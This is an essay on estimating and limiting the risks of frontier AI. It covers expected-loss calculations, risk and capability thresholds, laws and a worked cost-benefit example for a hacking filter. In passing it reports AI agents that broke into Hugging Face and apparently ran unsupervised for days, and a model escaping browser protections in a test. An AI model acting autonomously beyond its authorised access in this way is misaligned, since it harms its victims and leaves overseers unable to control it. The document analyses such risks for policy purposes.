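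In 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, or SOARCA, which examined severe accidents at two working plants whose reactors were several times more powerful than the one in WASH-740. Even in scenarios where the operators' emergency measures failed, SOARCA found essentially no risk of early deaths from radiation among the public. This was mainly because less radioactive material would escape than older studies had assumed, and it would escape more slowly, giving people time to leave.

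The two studies did not remove the same safeguards, so comparing them does not show that early estimates of disaster are always too high. WASH-740 in effect assumed that the containment did not work, while SOARCA modelled how the containment would behave and assumed that nearly everyone nearby would evacuate. SOARCA shows that WASH-740's assumptions were a poor description of how the accidents SOARCA examined would unfold, but it does not prove that the 1957 figure was wrong given those assumptions.

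Engineers learned this largely without waiting for such accidents. They melted fuel in experiments, measured how radioactive particles settle inside a building and improved their computer models. AI researchers can similarly test single links in a chain, as the novice trial did. However, AI models and their users keep changing while researchers study them, unlike the physics of a reactor. The fall in estimates of harm from reactors is therefore no reason to expect estimates of AI harm to fall too.

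An estimate's stated margin of error can itself be too small. WASH-1400, published in 1975, was the first study to attach probabilities to a broad range of reactor accidents. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probability for a core melt was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated its margins of error. The reviewers still supported the method, which later became a standard part of nuclear regulation.

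### The case against numbers

Critics of quantification in AI can also object that reports tend to repeat a figure such as 0.3% without its margin of error, so readers may mistake a guess for a measurement. A panel's median can look stable between surveys even when its members' estimates differ by a factor of 200. For rare disasters, rounding to the nearest power of ten, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, would be more honest, but it wouldn't help if the true value lies outside the whole range.

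The most extreme outcomes cause a deeper problem, because they can determine the average even though nobody has seen one. For example, if each class of disaster is ten times as harmful as the one before it but a fifth as likely, it adds twice as much to the average.

| Cost of the event | Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million |
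| $100 billion | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $800 million |

The estimate depends mainly on how many rows the analyst includes, and the analyst can learn almost nothing from past losses about where to stop. The total is $700 million a year with three rows and $1.5 billion with four. A fifth row would more than double it again.

An estimate based on known scenarios leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, however carefully an analyst quantifies the known ones. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, notes that common sense limits how much harm to expect from most projects, since even a catastrophic bridge collapse will not kill a billion people. It argues that developers of frontier AI do not know the limits they are working within, and should expect dangers that nobody could have listed beforehand. Collman, Rogero and Brewer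 write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and many experts would put the chance of such outcomes far lower than they do. But their point about limits does not depend on the exact chance.

The model itself may also be wrong. If *q* is the probability that it omits something important, the overall risk is

(1 − *q*) × (risk if the model is right) + *q* × (risk if it is wrong)

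Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 4%. The overall risk is then about 0.3%, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. More careful estimates of the model's inputs would hardly change the result. But the 5% and the 4% are even harder to justify than the original 0.1%, so the correction may just add more guesswork.

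### Ask about the parts or the whole?

Some critics accept numerical estimates but think SaferAI asks for the wrong ones. They would describe the AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask directly how much damage it would do, because experts can then allow for effects that SaferAI's formula leaves out. For example, if attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, but companies will also spend more on defence, governments may step in, and attackers may run out of easy victims.

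These critics also distrust expert agreement about the individual stages of an attack. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the stages fit together. An analyst who asks only about the stages will miss this disagreement, having already decided how they fit together.

In SaferAI's experience, experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question down improved experts' answers, but none of them concerned AI. Two experts asked to estimate total damage may imagine different attacks, and nobody can then tell whether they disagree about AI or interpreted the question differently. A single total also doesn't show defenders which stage of an attack they should strengthen their defenses against.

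The two methods work best as a check on each other. Halstead and Righetti's worm survey used both, and part of the gap between the model's estimate and the experts' arose because the model covered only the first worm. When a gap has no such simple explanation, the analyst can ask the experts what they considered that the model leaves out. If they name something specific, such as a government response, the analyst can add it to the model. If they can't, their total may be little more than an impression. Deciding which method is right still requires evidence from outside both.

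### The case for numbers

Collman and colleagues think advanced AI is poorly understood, but they still want more quantification of its risks. They examined five companies' safety frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. In their view, developers who proceed without numbers are still judging the risk to be acceptable, but nobody else can inspect that judgement. They want companies to publish their estimates, even if the numbers are guesses, and to include the chance that the company has failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability. Where understanding is poor, a good assessment should report high uncertainty.

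Collman and colleagues expect outsiders to attack whatever numbers a company publishes, and see that criticism as much of the reason to publish them. The biological estimates support this view. Because Righetti published his parameters, a critic can accept his number of would-be attackers, reject his figure for laboratory success, and recalculate. Nobody can do that with a statement that a model poses a "significant" risk. Collman and colleagues think companies avoid honest estimates because the results would look unacceptable. The danger is that the same pressure could also lead a company to publish a flattering estimate backed by an impressive quantitative model.

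Numerical estimates can also be publicly shown to be wrong, which is the best argument for making them. Murray and colleagues give an example from one of their ransomware models, which predicts that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt files. They expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercriminals to notice. If AI solves every task and no increase appears, something in the model is probably wrong.

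Safeguards complicate even this test. The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, so if attacks don't increase, its defenders could say that safeguards had kept criminals from using the AI. Murray and colleagues have partly ruled out this defence, because they left safeguards out of the calculation on the grounds that they think determined attackers could get round them. If that is true, actual losses should be fairly close to what they would be without safeguards, and a large error should show up within a year or two.

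Yearly losses are far less informative about epidemics. The chance of ten years without a deliberate epidemic is 98.5% at Righetti's baseline rate of 0.15% a year and 90% at his rate of about 1% a year with AI, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. It would take about 350 years without one to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. Trials of single steps, such as the one with novices, can produce results in months.

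## How should an estimate bear on the decision to release?

A company that has an estimate of harm still has to decide how much harm is too much and what it would give up to prevent it. It can set a limit in advance and compare the estimate with it, or it can weigh the drawbacks of each safeguard against the harm it prevents.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples from older industries. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

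AI companies mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds rather than estimates of consequences. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The threshold doesn't include the probability of an attack or an estimate of the damage.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they define directly how much risk is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that a company first define the risk it will accept, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also want regulators to explore risk thresholds, since regulators have the most legitimate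 claim to define them. If estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly.

Righetti's bioterrorism model can show how a company might get from a limit on risk to a limit on ability. Suppose that a release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic, and consider only the 20 million STEM graduates. If *L* is the share of them who could make a virus, their contribution to the yearly probability is

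20 million × *L* × 33% × 0.03 per million × 20% ≈ 0.04 × *L*

To add 0.1 percentage points, AI would have to raise *L* from 1% to about 3.5%, so 3.5% becomes the capability threshold. If AI also doubled the share of graduates who try, the threshold would fall to about 1.8%. A trial would need roughly 550 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3.5%, so a company would probably test something easier to measure and hope that it is a good substitute.

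A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company that has just paid to train a model to accept whatever risk the model turns out to pose. It also lets the company compare its biological and cyber risks and spend more on reducing the larger one. But someone has to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and a company that wants to meet the limit can choose assumptions that lower the estimate. Uncertainty is an even bigger obstacle. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly probability of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so he could not say confidently whether an AI with those abilities would meet a 1% limit.

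Schuett later led a survey of 166 experts on these questions, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. They answered in autumn 2024, before Righetti, SaferAI and GovAI had published their estimates. Those estimates show that the calculation is possible, but their wide ranges do little to refute the experts' concern about reliability.

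Companies have largely adopted the last step of the 2024 proposal without the first two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all scored below 25%. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

### Where companies and legislators draw the line

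OpenAI does define "severe". Its definition, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a much higher line than the state laws do.

| Line | People killed or badly injured | Financial damage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None given |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
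| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable" risk |

Amendments to the New York law later brought it closer to California's. Neither state puts a number on the probability.

A worm as costly as NotPetya, at about $10 billion, would do ten times the $1 billion in damage in California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. It might not meet California's definition either, because SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who used a model to write a worm and then released it personally could fall outside the law's definition. The ransomware attacks in the earlier example cost $5 billion a year, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. Righetti's epidemics, which by definition kill more than 10,000 people, are severe enough to meet all three thresholds, but someone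 would still have to decide whether a yearly probability of 1% makes the risk "material".

The European Union's Code of Practice lets the companies that sign it decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems* explains that signatories must model how a risk could lead to harm, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with acceptance criteria. The estimate can be a range of percentages multiplied by a range of losses in euros, or a single word such as "moderate", so a company can follow the Code without publishing or even calculating a numerical probability.

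The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the testing, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company will accept a yearly epidemic risk of up to 1%. The median estimate from Righetti's reviewers, 0.6% with AI, would be within this limit. If the company halved the limit to 0.5% to leave a margin, the same estimate would be too high. Even that margin is modest, given that the reviewers' interval reached 3.3%. According to *Open Problems*, companies often leave out safety margins.

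### What is a safeguard worth?

A threshold can tell a company that it needs more protection, but not which safeguards are worth their cost. For that, the company needs two estimates of harm for each safeguard:

value of safeguard = *H*(without it) − *H*(with it) − cost − benefits it blocks

The last two terms can be large. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. Blocked benefits are harder to estimate, because nobody records the loss when a defender fails to find a flaw.

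In an invented example, a company is about to release a model that is good at hacking. Without a filter, the model would benefit its legitimate users by $600 million over the year, and the company's analysts are 90% confident that it would add between $20 million and $2 billion in harm. A filter would prevent 60% of that harm, but it would cost $40 million to run and would block useful security work worth $110 million.

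If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the median harm is $200 million and the mean is about $530 million. The table shows the net benefit of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Harm without the filter | Release without the filter | Release with the filter | Hold the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (low end) | **+580** | +442 | 0 |
| 200 (median) | **+400** | +370 | 0 |
| 530 (mean) | +70 | **+238** | 0 |
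| 2,000 (high end) | −1,400 | −350 | **0** |

The best choice changes twice within the interval. Releasing the model unprotected is best if the harm is below $250 million, releasing it with the filter is best between $250 million and about $1.1 billion, and holding it back is best above that. On this curve, the probabilities of those three cases are about 56%, 33% and 11%.

The filter is therefore more likely than not to cost more than it saves, but it is still the right choice on average because its mean value is $168 million. An analyst who used the median would have rejected it, because the medians of the biological and cyber estimates are lower than their means.

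Some decision-makers would want a more cautious rule than choosing the highest average, but cautious rules do not all lead to the same choice. One is to choose the option whose worst result within the interval is least bad, which here means holding the model back. Another is to choose the option with the smallest largest regret, where regret is the gap between what a choice delivers and what the best choice would have delivered. The company's largest possible regret is $1.4 billion for an unfiltered release, $580 million for holding the model back and $350 million for the filter, so under this rule it would choose the filter.

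A risk threshold leads to the same choice in this case. If the company accepts at most a 5% chance of adding over $1 billion in harm, the unfiltered release fails, at about 12%, and the filtered release passes, at about 4%. ALARP would favour the filter even if the harm were known to be $200 million. Although the filter would then prevent $120 million of harm at a total cost of $150 million, British practice excuses an operator from a safety measure only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

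*Open Problems* describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because some harms are hard to price. Another weakness of the example is that it counts everyone's gains and losses. A company that counted only its own would include the $40 million and any lost sales but hardly any of the harm, since most victims have no connection to it, and it would probably leave the filter out. That is a reason to let someone other than the company set the rule.

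### Restricted releases in 2026

A company can also give different users different protections. Suppose the company in the example lets vetted security teams use the model without the filter. This recovers $80 million of the blocked work, costs $10 million in checks, and lets through another 2% of the original harm because a few people slip past the vetting. At every point in the interval, this option is better than giving everyone the filter, so the company can choose it without settling how large the harm would be. But if bad vetting let through 20% of the original harm instead of 2%, this option would be worse than filtering everyone once that harm exceeded $350 million.

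Anthropic and OpenAI both made choices like this in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, with different safeguards for each.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. The standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that a group of testers can use the model for such work, and that OpenAI expects to widen access for defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's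 most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the limits will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses.

The public case for these decisions seems to have been based on what the models could do, with little about how much harm would follow. For example, Anthropic's findings on biological misuse for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 don't estimate harm in deaths or money. Righetti, SaferAI and GovAI gathered their figures before any of these models was announced.

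The worm study comes closest to an estimate for Astra's situation. But Halstead and Righetti's figure of billions of dollars a year applies only if AI lets many moderately skilled attackers develop an elite exploit, and Astra's published tests don't establish that it would. eWeek reports that in one of these tests, the model broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. An attack through a browser normally needs the victim to open a page, so it would not count as an elite exploit. The estimate also assumes that anyone can download the AI, but OpenAI keeps Astra on its own servers.

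The experts whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most. Choosing a policy requires an estimate of the harm under each one, so two experts could agree that an unprotected release would cost $5 billion a year and still choose different policies, because one trusts the vetting of defenders and the other expects the weights to leak.

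### Is a threshold enough without a probability?

Critics think that companies' current rules leave too much to the companies' judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised to back that phrase with stronger requirements. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the directions for preventing misuse fine but says it is very unclear how much assurance is enough. *Open Problems* makes the related criticism that if a threshold is not tied to a particular way of causing harm, it is difficult to justify the choice of safeguards or to know how strong they should be.

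Vague wording has already led to a dispute. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its framework required at the High cyber level. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown that it could. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition. Clearer wording might have settled this argument, but a numerical limit on risk would not have, because the argument was about when a safeguard becomes compulsory.

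Companies have a reasonable case for using capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. A test of hacking ability can give a usable answer before a release, while a probability of catastrophe may remain uncertain by a factor of 100 after months of work. Even *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But these thresholds are a substitute for a limit on risk, and a company that has never stated that limit cannot show that its thresholds are set at the right level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible to outsiders.

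After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development and deployment, and says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The reviews assess whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, so the outcome still depends on what the reviewers consider sufficient.

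OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the whole industry agree on successive capability thresholds, and that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Shared thresholds would reduce the disadvantage of being more careful than competitors. But perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking test, since two models could predict text equally well while only one had learned to write exploits.
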